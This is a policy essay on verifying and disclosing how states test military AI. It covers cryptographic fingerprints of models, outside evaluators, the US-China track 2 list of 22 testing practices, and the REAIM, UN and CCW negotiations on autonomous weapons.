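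In practice, governments hide more than this rule requires. In early 2022, for example, DOT&E produced a second, restricted version of its annual report for the first time. POGO's *F-35 Program Stagnated in 2021* complained that the meaningful details about the F-35 fighter appeared only in the restricted version. Breaking Defense compared the two versions and found little in the restricted F-35 section that would surprise people who followed the programme closely.

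Two years later, the office finished its most comprehensive report on the jet and marked it classified. Capaccio reports in *F-35's capstone test report is stamped classified by Pentagon* that it assessed how well the F-35 would do against a variety of current and future aircraft and air defences, which an enemy would very much like to know. The Pentagon released a redacted version nine months later, after a freedom-of-information request from POGO, a watchdog. Bloomberg Law's *Declassified F-35 Report Details Reliability and Security Woes* (2024) described guns that don't shoot straight, poor reliability and unresolved concerns about cyber defence. So the Pentagon could disclose much of the merely embarrassing material without releasing the dangerous material.

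In wartime, even a company's name can be sensitive. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, withheld the names of two Ukrainian firms in one of its drone programmes. ArcticToday's *Jammed and confused* reports that a Russian attack had recently destroyed one firm's production facilities.

A state can disclose information about its tests privately. CNAS points out that officers who talk privately can aim a message at one audience and feel less pressure to save face. This makes it easier to admit a fault that would embarrass a minister, but it doesn't make it safer to reveal a fault that the rival could exploit, because the rival is the one being told.

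### Announcements that cost nothing

CNAS warns that a state's statements about the responsible use of AI are unconvincing if its conduct contradicts them, and can weaken the norm they were meant to support. Even detailed documents can be hard to check. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in the proceedings of a workshop run by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, looked at system cards, in which developers describe a model's uses, limits and test results. The cards often describe a version of the model that outsiders can't obtain, and a hostile state may have reasons to exaggerate or understate its model's abilities.

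An announcement is more credible if it admits something damaging or describes events the rival already partly knows about. Incident reports can do both. In 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. American investigators published findings that included the crew's confusion over new touchscreen controls. The navy then announced that it would return to physical throttles on its destroyers. A foreign navy could compare the report with what it knew about the collision, and later look for the new throttles.

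Rivals would find an AI accident harder to check, because the repair may consist of changing a few numbers in a model. They could still see whether the state withdrew the system, restricted where it flew or invited questions. Shoker and colleagues list unsettled problems, including what counts as an incident, why states would take part and how to ensure accurate reports.

*Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* (Argüello, 2026) proposes agreed contact points and procedures for reporting serious incidents, along with test records and change logs that would let investigators reconstruct what happened. Argüello recommends setting up the channels before a crisis, which is right but may not be enough, because a state may refuse to use them. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a call from the American defence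 secretary.

### Staged trials and boasts

Militaries like to publicise successful trials. The US Air Force announced that a YFQ-44A drone had fired a missile at a digital target, and stressed that humans still oversee the release of weapons (Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*). The US Navy announced a second successful demonstration of autonomous systems working together (ASDNews, *Navy Demos AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, 2026). In 2024, Chinese state television showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during an exercise with Cambodia.

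A rival learns from announcements like these that the equipment exists and has worked at least once. Such information about capability is the kind most likely to make a rival speed up. The rival learns little about how careful the state is, because a careless state can also repeat a trial until it works and then release the video.

An observed failure is better evidence that a trial was honest. In June 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit let a Defense News reporter watch tests of attack drones in Alaska. The story, which UAS Vision reprinted as *Jammed and Confused*, includes an official's admission that American drone capabilities were lagging. A state would not stage such an admission to frighten an enemy. But the unit also had a point to make at home, as its officials said the event showed how hard it is to move fast in a slow bureaucracy.

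Observers learn much more if they control the conditions. Suppose a careful state's drone completes 99% of missions and a careless state's completes 80%. If the observers pick ten missions at random, the careful state's drone completes all ten about 90% of the time and the careless state's about 11%, so ten successes are about eight times as likely if the state is careful. If the hosts choose the missions and rehearse until both drones succeed every time, the successes don't help observers tell the two states apart. The observers should therefore choose the aircraft, the hour and the targets' hiding places on the day of the test.

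### Swapped software and digital fingerprints

Even a perfect test proves little if troops receive a different version of the system. A state may field a different version without meaning to deceive anyone. In its 2024 report on the F-35, DOT&E warned that the programme hadn't adequately planned to finish operational tests of the jet's upgraded hardware before units received several of the aircraft. The 2025 volume lists differences between tested and fielded systems among the causes of inadequate testing. A state can change software in minutes, and outsiders can't see the change.

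A state could partly address this problem with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single pixel or parameter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same string, so the string works as the file's fingerprint.

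1. Testers freeze the files that matter: the model, the rest of the software, the settings, the test pictures with their right answers, and the pass mark.
2. They add a long secret random number to each file. Without it, a rival could discover a short file by guessing. If the pass mark is a whole percentage, for instance, the rival need only compute about 100 fingerprints and see which one matches.
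3. They compute the fingerprints and publish them before the test, somewhere the state can't alter them later, such as the archives of several other governments.
4. They run the test and announce the result.
5. Later, perhaps after an accident, the state shows an inspector one of the files and its random number. The inspector repeats the calculation. If the strings match, the file is the one that the state had before the test.

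The state doesn't have to reveal its whole test set. It can compute a digital fingerprint of each picture, combine the fingerprints in pairs repeatedly until one remains, and publish that one. The rival can then ask to see particular pictures, and the state can prove that they belonged to the original set while keeping the others secret. If 5% of the pictures weren't what the state had claimed, an inspector who chose 59 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the misdescribed pictures.

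A matching fingerprint shows only that the file hasn't changed since a certain date, and what it leaves unproved is more important.

The test may have been irrelevant. If every picture shows a tank in July, the fingerprint will preserve a bad test. The state can help the rival check for this by opening some of the pictures, but the rival also has to know where the state intends to use the weapon.

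The result may be false, because the fingerprint doesn't show that anybody ran the model on the pictures. Cryptographers can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular model earned a particular score without revealing the model or the test. Producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model, so for now it is practical mainly for small models.

The state may also have run the test many times. If its drone were only 90% reliable and it published fingerprints for 20 attempts at the 29-mission test, it would have a 62% chance of at least one pass. It could then reveal a pass and keep the other results secret. To prevent this, states could number every entry and agree to treat any result that stays secret as a failure.

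Finally, the weapon in the field may run different software from the version the state tested. Every legitimate update changes the fingerprint, so the state would have to publish a new one each time, which would show rivals how often it updates. A fingerprint of an agent's model would also not reflect changes in the agent's memory.

A rival that captures or salvages a drone could check its software without the owner's help, if the rival can read the drone's memory and the state has also published the random number. Publishing the number would do little harm for a large model, because nobody could guess the model. The possibility of capture would give a state some reason not to lie about what it fields.

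Fingerprints could also help after an accident. Each day, a state could publish one for the file of orders loaded into every drone near a tense border. If a drone then attacked a ship, the state could disclose that day's file to show it contained no order to attack. The rival would still have to consider whether somebody had sent the order by radio.

### Outside evaluators and inspectors

An outside evaluator could deal with the problem of false results. The state would put its model on an isolated computer in its own building, and the evaluator would check the model's fingerprint. The evaluator would then load test pictures that the state had never seen, run the model, and announce only whether it had passed. Afterwards, both sides would watch the storage drives being destroyed. The rival would know that a real test had taken place without seeing the model or its exact scores.

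Much then depends on who does the evaluating. China wouldn't trust an American company, and the United States wouldn't give a Chinese company access to its missiles. A neutral body would need experts who understood both sides' weapons, and intelligence services would want to recruit them. It would also need realistic images of the targets, which the state might consider more secret than the model.

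In nuclear arms control, inspectors similarly had to check a weapon without learning its design. From 1996 to 2002, American and Russian experts and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on instruments that would measure plutonium in a sealed container and show only a green or red light. The three parties made technical progress but never put the system into regular use. Software is even harder to verify because, unlike plutonium, it can be copied or replaced over a radio link. Shoker and colleagues note that efforts to monitor AI have concentrated on hardware for this reason.

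Argüello suggests that states start with a less sensitive step, reviewing one another's frameworks for testing military AI. Nuclear operators have long reviewed one another's safety practices without necessarily revealing secrets. Reviewers could ask whether testers have the power to stop a programme and see how they handled a recent failure, without examining a weapon. This would give them better evidence that a state tests carefully than a manual does, though the state could still choose its best office for the visit and prepare it in advance.

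On-site inspection could address swapping more directly. If a tenth of a fleet ran software that didn't match the published fingerprint, inspectors who checked 29 drones at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch. But the inspectors would have to trust the equipment that reads the software, and the owner could install a new version once they left. Repeated visits at short notice would make cheating harder, but they would also give foreign officers regular access to front-line weapons, which few states would accept.

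Joint tests are common only between friendly states. DOT&E runs a programme that lets the United States and partner countries use one another's test ranges. Rivals have also held joint tests at least once. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to settle a dispute over how to check limits on their size. They could agree on a method because an explosion's size is a physical quantity that both sides could measure. Two states that wanted to test a drone together would first have to agree on what it should be able to do.

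## What have American, Chinese and other experts agreed on testing?

American, Chinese, Indian and European experts have agreed on how states should test military AI, though not on what any weapon should be able to do. In December 2024, after nearly two years of discussion, they completed a list of 22 practices, which CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises. They met in a track 2 dialogue, where academics and former officials hold talks but can't commit their governments to anything.

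### Who wrote the paper, and why

CNAS refers readers to INHR, a non-governmental organisation, for the full paper. CNAS does not name the participants in its announcement, but says earlier meetings included academics and former officials with military, diplomatic, intelligence, legal, corporate and computer-science backgrounds, some of them from Russia.

Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, probably took part. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), he describes a dialogue held in Thailand in May 2024, where the Americans hoped to finalise proposed testing standards. This was very probably the same group, because the subject and timing match and CNAS (2024) carries extracts from his interview.

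The group had started with definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. A former senior American official, who spoke to DefenseScoop anonymously, said the Chinese preferred to begin with broad principles. So the group acted out an accident in which one country's weapon killed another country's pilot and the owner blamed the algorithm. The participants quickly saw that nobody would believe the owner unless it had already done a great deal of work on safety and openness. According to the official, this persuaded the Chinese to discuss details. That is an American account of what changed Chinese minds, but it explains why the group ended up writing about tests.

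### The 22 practices

*AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* gives the full wording of the practices and labels each with a letter. CNAS's summary usually keeps only the first sentence of each, omitting some of the most demanding parts. Ten practices cover design and development.

| | What the practice asks for |
|---|---|
| A | Test data from conditions as close as possible to real operations, with a record of where the data came from |
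| B | Test methods that suit how far engineers can interpret the system, with clear measures of performance |
| C | Testing requirements from the start of design |
| D | Continual testing until the system retires, including before each move to a different environment |
| E | Tests in harsh and changing conditions, including unusual cases and safe ways to fail |
| F | A plan for when to use simulation and how to validate it |
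| G | A plan for reporting results to commanders and civilian leaders |
| H | Tests of whether operators can supervise the system in operational conditions |
| I | Special attention to language models and other generative AI |
| J | Tests that let lawyers judge whether the system complies with the law |

The full text of Practice I is stricter than CNAS's summary. It requires that errors by generative AI in critical decision support and weapon control stay within "negligible limits", which developers must specify and testers must check.

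Another five cover deployment.

| | What the practice asks for |
|---|---|
| K | Tests of the whole system and its connections to older equipment |
| L | A search for hazards before each new use, and rules for updating models in the field |
| M | Red teams and plans for catastrophic errors, especially in strategic command and control |
| N | Checks that fielded systems still meet their goals, with special care over systems that learn in use |
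| O | Good management of data throughout the system's life |

The last seven, on standards, incidents and confidence-building, are mostly for governments.

| | What the practice asks for |
|---|---|
| P | Use of civilian and professional standards, such as those of ISO and IEEE |
| Q | Thought about what role the UN or expert bodies should have |
| R | Dialogue between governments about lessons learned, and training for officers, engineers, lawyers and politicians |
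| S | Standards for investigating and fixing the causes of serious incidents |
| T | Publication of parts of each state's testing process |
| U | Thought about which practices could become binding, and how to enforce them |
| V | Precaution until states have more experience |

The wording gets softer as the list moves from practices for engineers to practices for governments. The word "must" appears in six of the first 15 practices and in none of the last seven. In practices Q, S and U, the request to governments is only to "consider" something.

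### Retesting and learning in the field

Practice D calls for tests before "every re-deployment to a different operational environment", though these may be smaller than the original tests. Practice L adds that the team should find and deal with new hazards before the move, and that the plan should specify what units in the field may do to a model. Both practices would apply to the brigade's move to a desert coast.

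It is unclear what counts as a "different" environment. A brigade's environment arguably changes when it drives 40 kilometres from open fields into a town, and also when the enemy buys new camouflage nets. Depending on how strictly the word is read, the army would have to test all the time or almost never. The practice could have required new tests whenever a system leaves its operating envelope, meaning the conditions in which it passed the old ones.

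Practice N warns that a system that keeps learning after deployment may end up in a state nobody has tested and gives attackers more opportunities. Suppose the drone flies 20 missions a day and retrains itself every night. After 30 days without a failure it has 600 successes, which would support a reliability of 99.5% if the software had stayed the same. But each version flew only 20 missions, which supports 86%, and tomorrow's version hasn't flown at all. An enemy could also put out decoys until the drone learned to ignore real tanks.

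The experts asked for "special care" with learning in the field, above all for lethal weapons, but they did not ban it or set a limit on it. A safer option that still fits the text would be to let the drone record data but not change itself. Engineers would then retrain the model at a base, repeat the tests and release a new version. This is slower, and an army whose enemy changes tactics every week may not want to wait.

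### Investigating accidents

Practice S covers serious incidents in exercises as well as operations. It suggests standards on four matters:

- which incidents need an investigation, and whether anybody from outside the country should take part
- how investigators get access to secret information, and what they publish
- how the owner fixes the fault
- how much the owner tells other states

The former official told DefenseScoop that neither country would let the other lead an inquiry into its forces. The aim was therefore for the country that owned the weapon to run an inquiry that others could trust. The weapon would then stay out of service until it was fixed. The official thought this part of the guidelines could make weapons safer in practice.

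A shared standard would be hard to achieve. Britain and the United States are close allies, yet after a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado in 2003, the American investigation blamed the aircraft's transponder more than the British investigation did. A shared standard might not have ended that disagreement, but it could have settled beforehand which records each side had to hand over. A state at war would also be reluctant to ground every drone of one type because one misfired.

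### Publishing criteria, and precaution

Under Practice T, states would publish parts of their testing process "where possible given national security considerations". These include documentation standards, procedures for legal review, and the criteria for deciding how rigorous a test must be and how severe an accident is. The list doesn't include test results, so a state could comply without disclosing where its weapons fail.

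The Chinese experts' acceptance of this is surprising, since many of China's standards are closed. The United States already published much of what the practice calls for.

Under Practice V, states should follow the precautionary principle until they have more experience, approaching new products with disputed or unknown effects "using caution, pause, and review". The principle comes from environmental law. Environmental regulators can often wait, but an army that urgently needs a jammer can't, so the practice is better suited to software that recommends targets. It doesn't specify how much experience states need before they can stop following the principle. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy takes the opposite approach, with a 30-day deadline for new models.

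### How much of this was new?

Almost all of the first 15 practices would be familiar to an American tester, because the Department of Defense's documents of 2024 and 2025 also call for early involvement of testers, validated simulations, red teams, tests with ordinary operators and monitoring after deployment. The American documents and the 22 practices appeared within months of each other, and the US delegation briefed Pentagon officials before the Thailand meeting, so it is hard to say who borrowed from whom. The experts also addressed language models, whereas the department's 2024 manual leaves out generative AI. They wrote about joint standards for investigations, a role for the UN and a possible binding agreement, which test manuals do not usually cover.

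This agreement would be routine among Americans alone, but it means more because Chinese experts joined it. Bresnick's review of Chinese articles also pointed to flaws in China's framework for testing AI, according to The Diplomat (2024), so Chinese readers may have had more to learn from the list than American readers.

More seriously, the list contains no pass marks, no timetable for repeating tests and no means of enforcement. Its terms "negligible" and "appropriate" could mean almost anything. The former official recalled an argument about acceptable error rates in which a Chinese participant appalled the Americans by proposing a 75% safety level, possibly as a joke. An army would need 11 trials without a failure to show 75% reliability and 2,995 to show 99.9%, but it could truthfully say it followed all 22 practices with either standard.

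### Is agreement on words worth anything?

Shanahan makes a good case that writing down definitions was useful, because American and Chinese experts had been "talking past each other" about lethal autonomous weapons until they did so. For instance, the Chinese term for what the Americans called a "system" might translate as "platform". The difference matters in a test plan because testing a platform could mean testing the aircraft but not the software on the ground.

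Definitions can also change what a promise covers. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, China described lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) as having several features, including that nobody can stop them once they have started. Few armies would want such a weapon. Practice E calls for safe ways to fail "especially in high-risk LAWS", but the list of practices doesn't define the term. An American might take the phrase to cover many future drones, while somebody using the 2018 definition might think it covered no weapon now in service.

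The counterargument is that the paper didn't require any government to change a test, open a range or publish a document. Academics from a careless state could have endorsed it as easily as those from a careful one, so a rival learns nothing from it about how either army tests. R. David Edelman, who takes part in another US-China dialogue, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that such talks let people explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". That deniability makes it easier for experts to agree, but it also makes their agreement less informative.

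I think both arguments are right. The paper is poor evidence of how anyone tests, but it would save time if governments decided to negotiate, because they would start with wording that experts from both countries had accepted.

There is some evidence that ideas from track 2 reach leaders. A participant in the Thailand talks told DefenseScoop that the November 2023 meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi probably wouldn't have produced any results on AI without these dialogues, though participants have an obvious interest in saying so.

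### Brookings, Tsinghua and other channels

The best-known dialogue on AI and national security is between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It began in October 2019 and had gone through 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have funded it.

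Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that by early 2024 the two teams had agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human control, and that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed human control over nuclear weapons in November 2024. This is the clearest case of a track 2 idea that leaders later adopted, though the order of events doesn't prove that the experts caused the leaders' statement.

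The teams also wrote parallel glossaries, which compared how each government defines a term rather than seeking one shared definition. The first six entries covered weapons systems in general, unmanned ones, autonomous ones, the difference between autonomy and automation, lethality, and human-machine interaction. None of them is about testing, so a comparison of what each army means by "validation" would be a useful addition.

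The Chinese experts in this circle differ on how far to cooperate on testing. In Xiao and colleagues' collection, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua supports joint discussions on evaluation and safety testing. Qi Haotian of Peking University suggests that the two countries might "perhaps even, in the future" share some testing and validation practices. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, would rather deepen existing agreements on principle than rush into technical cooperation on military matters.

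The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems* is a draft based on two years of consultation among Chinese, American and other experts. They hoped to find limits before such systems became too common to restrict. The centre and Tsinghua also held four meetings of Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025, summarised in Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes China–Europe Track II Dialogue* (2026).

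### Official talks from 2024 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Harjani (2024), the meeting was between mid-level officials and was not aimed at any substantive outcome. *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reported that the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions. Ryan Hass, who runs the China centre at Brookings, later called the talks "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. The Biden administration didn't hold a second round.

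In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI. The first session took place that September as part of trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month the leaders agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

The two governments use different terms for the incidents. In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese government to "AI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. If American officials took it to mean only the most advanced models, and a drone with a simple vision model fired on a ship, only the Chinese would expect a message about it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*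 points out that the governments haven't said publicly who would staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what should happen after an alert. Practice S could help with the last two.

Qi proposes that officials use such a channel to find out whether a dangerous anomaly is real, faked or spreading, and leave blame for later. They would exchange a few agreed facts, such as the time of the event, any signs of faking and the steps taken to contain it.

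Testing was on the official agenda in November 2026, but for commercial models rather than weapons. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes notes that China's public summary of the dialogue didn't list such an exchange. No published account of official talks between 2024 and early December 2026 mentions testing military AI.

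Trump and Xi discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent says both sides agree that no major military operation should start "without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). An offensive ordered by a general would satisfy Bessent's wording even if untested drones chose every target.

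The American and Chinese militaries have their own channels, which would be a natural place to discuss tests. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and officers discussed safety at sea and in the air in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. The Chinese defence ministry's summaries, in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026) and *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026), don't mention AI.

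## What have governments agreed on testing?

Since 2023, groups of governments have endorsed several texts that favour testing military AI, a subject American and Chinese officials have not discussed in public. None of the texts legally requires a state to test anything, and neither the United States nor China has endorsed the most detailed one.

### The Political Declaration and its standing in Washington

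The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in The Hague on 16 February 2023. Under one of its ten measures, as reprinted in the trade magazine Defense and Munitions, states should ensure that their military AI undergoes "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" for safety, security and effectiveness, within well-defined uses and throughout the system's life.

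If a system keeps learning or updating, states should also check that its critical safety features still work, for instance by monitoring it. For the brigade's drone, those features would include the function that brings it home when it loses contact, but probably not its ability to recognise trucks. If the drone retrained itself until it missed half the trucks, only the general call for testing throughout its life would apply, and that call doesn't specify how often to test.

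Two other measures would make a tester's job easier. The first is for states to give each system explicit, well-defined uses, which testers need to set a sensible pass mark. The second is for states to let their own defence personnel audit data sources, design procedures and documentation, so a state can comply without showing anything to a rival.

The declaration has no legal force. By late 2023, 47 states had endorsed it, and the number passed 50 the following year, but China and Russia were not among them. Endorsing states met in Maryland in March 2024 and formed working groups, including one on assurance.

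The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn the declaration or done much with it. In January 2026 the Pentagon set its 30-day deadline for deploying new models, which is hard to reconcile with rigorous testing, and a month later the United States declined to endorse a text similar to the declaration in Spain. But some of the declaration's ideas survive in American policy. In the June memorandum on national security, the administration ordered officials to write standard test methods, and in September American diplomats in Geneva recommended that states exchange information about how they apply the law to autonomous weapons.

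### The REAIM summits

The United States launched its declaration at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series started by the Netherlands and South Korea. Each of the three summits so far has produced a document that is not legally binding.

| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
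| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 on the day, 45 later | No | No |

The figures for the first two summits come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn, says that 35 of the 85 states at the third summit endorsed its declaration. The later list of 45 is in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

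The Seoul document named test and evaluation protocols among the subjects states should keep discussing. The 2026 REAIM text is more specific. Its paragraph 15 asks states to promote robust TEVV and write it into their policies, doctrines and procurement. It also adds two conditions that would affect how a programme tests.

Under paragraph 15, states should, where appropriate, qualify or certify systems against "requirements proportionate to intended benefits and risks". Matching requirements to risks is consistent with American practice, but matching them to benefits could be read in opposite ways. One army might test a jammer lightly because soldiers need it urgently, while another might test it heavily because many lives will depend on it.

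Under the paragraph, states should also link each system to the uses for which they have tested and validated it. This is close to an operating envelope, so approval for a drone tested over northern farmland wouldn't cover flights over a desert coast. The condition would be especially useful for general-purpose language models, because a headquarters would have to list the jobs it had tested the model on, such as summarising supply reports, and treat every other job as untested. But the paragraph doesn't forbid untested uses or name anyone who could stop them.

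Other paragraphs fill some of the gaps. Under them, states should involve relevant personnel in development and testing, regularly update their risk assessments as systems, surroundings and threats change, keep audit trails, and have a way to report incidents. The text also includes a warning that AI may advance faster than the methods for assuring it, which matches the experience of testers whose suppliers replace models every few months.

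Paragraph 23 is about openness between states. It recommends voluntary confidence-building measures:

- sharing information on policies, oversight, legal reviews and methods of risk assessment
- seminars, table-top exercises and exchanges of lessons learned
- visits to facilities or centres of excellence, where feasible
- arrangements for communicating in a crisis

The list does not include test methods or test results. A state could discuss its test methods under "lessons learned" or invite visitors to a test range, but it could also do everything on the list without mentioning a test. The 22 expert practices of 2024 went further and included a call for states to publish their criteria for how rigorous a test must be.

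Delegates gave Reuters several reasons for the low number of endorsements. Some governments hesitated to sign joint texts while relations between the United States and Europe were so uncertain. Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR, who advised on the process, said that some were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, spoke of a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves when their adversaries don't. This argument is less convincing for testing than for a ban on a useful weapon, because an army that skips tests is often the first to suffer from faults they could have found.

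The list of endorsers is a poor guide to which countries test well. Britain, France, Ukraine, Turkey and Pakistan are on it, but the United States is not, even though it publishes far more about its tests than most of them. Endorsing the text requires almost nothing of a government, so a rival learns little from whether a government endorses it.

RSIS notes that the 2026 text also left out three of the five core recommendations from REAIM's expert commission. Two of them, a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts, could have given states somewhere to compare test methods between summits. The A Coruña meeting ended without any indication of whether there would be a fourth summit.

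### The UN General Assembly

The Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored two UN General Assembly resolutions on AI in the military domain and its implications for peace and security, resolution 79/239 in 2024 and resolution 80/58 in 2025. Between the two, the Secretary-General published a report that included states' views. The second resolution called for a three-day informal exchange in Geneva, which the organisers scheduled for June 2026.

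None of this could create a duty to test. Officials at an informal exchange can compare practices but can't adopt rules, and the Assembly's resolutions on such matters are recommendations, including any on military AI from the session that opened in September 2026. But the Assembly reaches more governments, because every UN member has a vote there, including the United States, China and the many states that never sent anyone to A Coruña.

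### A testing clause for autonomous weapons

The oldest of these talks cover only autonomous weapons and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that regulates particular weapons through separate protocols. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they told a group of governmental experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The elements were to form the basis of a text that might or might not become a treaty.

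The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft. The 18 December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), said states should make sure people understand what a weapon can and can't do and what effects to expect in different circumstances. It gave "testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments" as one way to do this. The group had provisionally accepted the wording, on the understanding that no part was final until the whole text was.

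Under that draft, states "should" test a weapon before they deploy it, but they "must" have an effective way to investigate incidents that may have broken the law. The draft was therefore firmer about investigating such incidents than about the tests that might prevent them.

In March 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots objected to relying on simulation. Its statement, *Box IV* (2026), warned that realistic simulations can indicate the behavior only of simpler, deterministic weapons and can't reliably test more complex ones. The coalition also wanted the whole section to become the basis for legal rules.

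The warning about simulation is sound, but determinism is the wrong criterion for deciding when to rely on it. A vision model with fixed parameters can be deterministic, always giving the same answer for the same picture, yet a simulator may still fail to show which real pictures the model will get wrong. The criterion should be whether live trials have shown that the weapon behaves the same way in the simulator and in the field, under the conditions where an army will use it. The word "including" in the draft allowed live trials but did not require them.

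By July 2026 the wording was closer to what campaigners wanted. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a draft report that called for testing and evaluation "in realistic and variable operational environments". The draft also required a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. The ICRC urged states to keep both provisions, because people have little control over a weapon if they can't predict what it will do.

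The text got weaker during the final session, which ran from 31 August to 4 September. At one point, it no longer had the word "realistic" before "simulations". According to a United Nations transcript, Australia accepted the paragraph but asked for the word to be restored, arguing that realistic simulations give people confidence in a weapon and help them judge whether its use would be lawful. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records another change, which the chair explained on 3 September. States would now ensure only that a weapon's effects *can* be understood, because understanding is hard to guarantee.

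That small edit could matter a good deal to a commander. The earlier wording requires the officer who launches the weapon to know how it behaves in snow, while the later wording might only require the answer to be in a test report, even if the officer has never seen it.

### What survived in September

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The report clearly kept the purpose of the testing clause. When In den Bosch presented the report a few days later, he said that its measures for reducing risk were based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. His remarks are in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting.

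But France told the same meeting that several things were missing and needed more work by experts, including the technical characteristics of tests and evaluations, legal reviews of modified weapons, and limits on how far a weapon may change the parameters of its own mission. The December draft had contained provisions on the last two. The United States also said the group had run out of time to agree on when and how states should review modifications.

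These omissions are a serious weakness for AI in particular, because developers retrain learned models often. If a text calls for understanding a weapon's effects but doesn't say what happens after a modification, it leaves open the question that testers of learned software face most often.

Another difficulty is the report's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components, operating together, that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without an operator's intervention. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) argues that under the new wording, the combination that counts as the weapon can change with circumstances and may be impossible to determine in advance.

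Suppose a brigade's drone sends a target's position to a missile launcher on Monday, and a radar does so on Tuesday. If the launcher fires without an operator stepping in, each combination may be a different autonomous weapon system. Testers can't examine every combination a network might form, and it becomes hard to define the test article, which is supposed to be an exact version of a system.

According to a United Nations transcript from the day of adoption, the chair also put on record that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. In the same transcript, Turkey says that the elements create no new legal obligations and that the report should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. Turkey had endorsed the Pathways to Action seven months earlier, so it evidently sees no conflict between promoting robust testing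 and keeping private the materials that an outside tester would most want to examine.

Supporters of a treaty were disappointed but didn't reject the result. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the report did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

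### What the governments wanted next

Russia told the preparatory meeting that international humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions or bans. It also argued that autonomous weapons have large advantages under humanitarian law. It accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to choose the form of that control, so it would presumably want to choose its own tests as well.

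The United States praised the report and asked for a mandate lasting several years, more sessions each year and perhaps subgroups for particular legal or technical questions. It also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they carry out their legal obligations, and called this a confidence-building and transparency measure in its own right. This is close to the argument for openness about testing, but the proposal concerns legal practice, and a state could take part without disclosing any test results.

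In a much shorter statement, China welcomed the report, supported the continued development of rules under the convention, and hoped for a mandate acceptable to everyone. That position is compatible with voting for either a treaty or more discussion.

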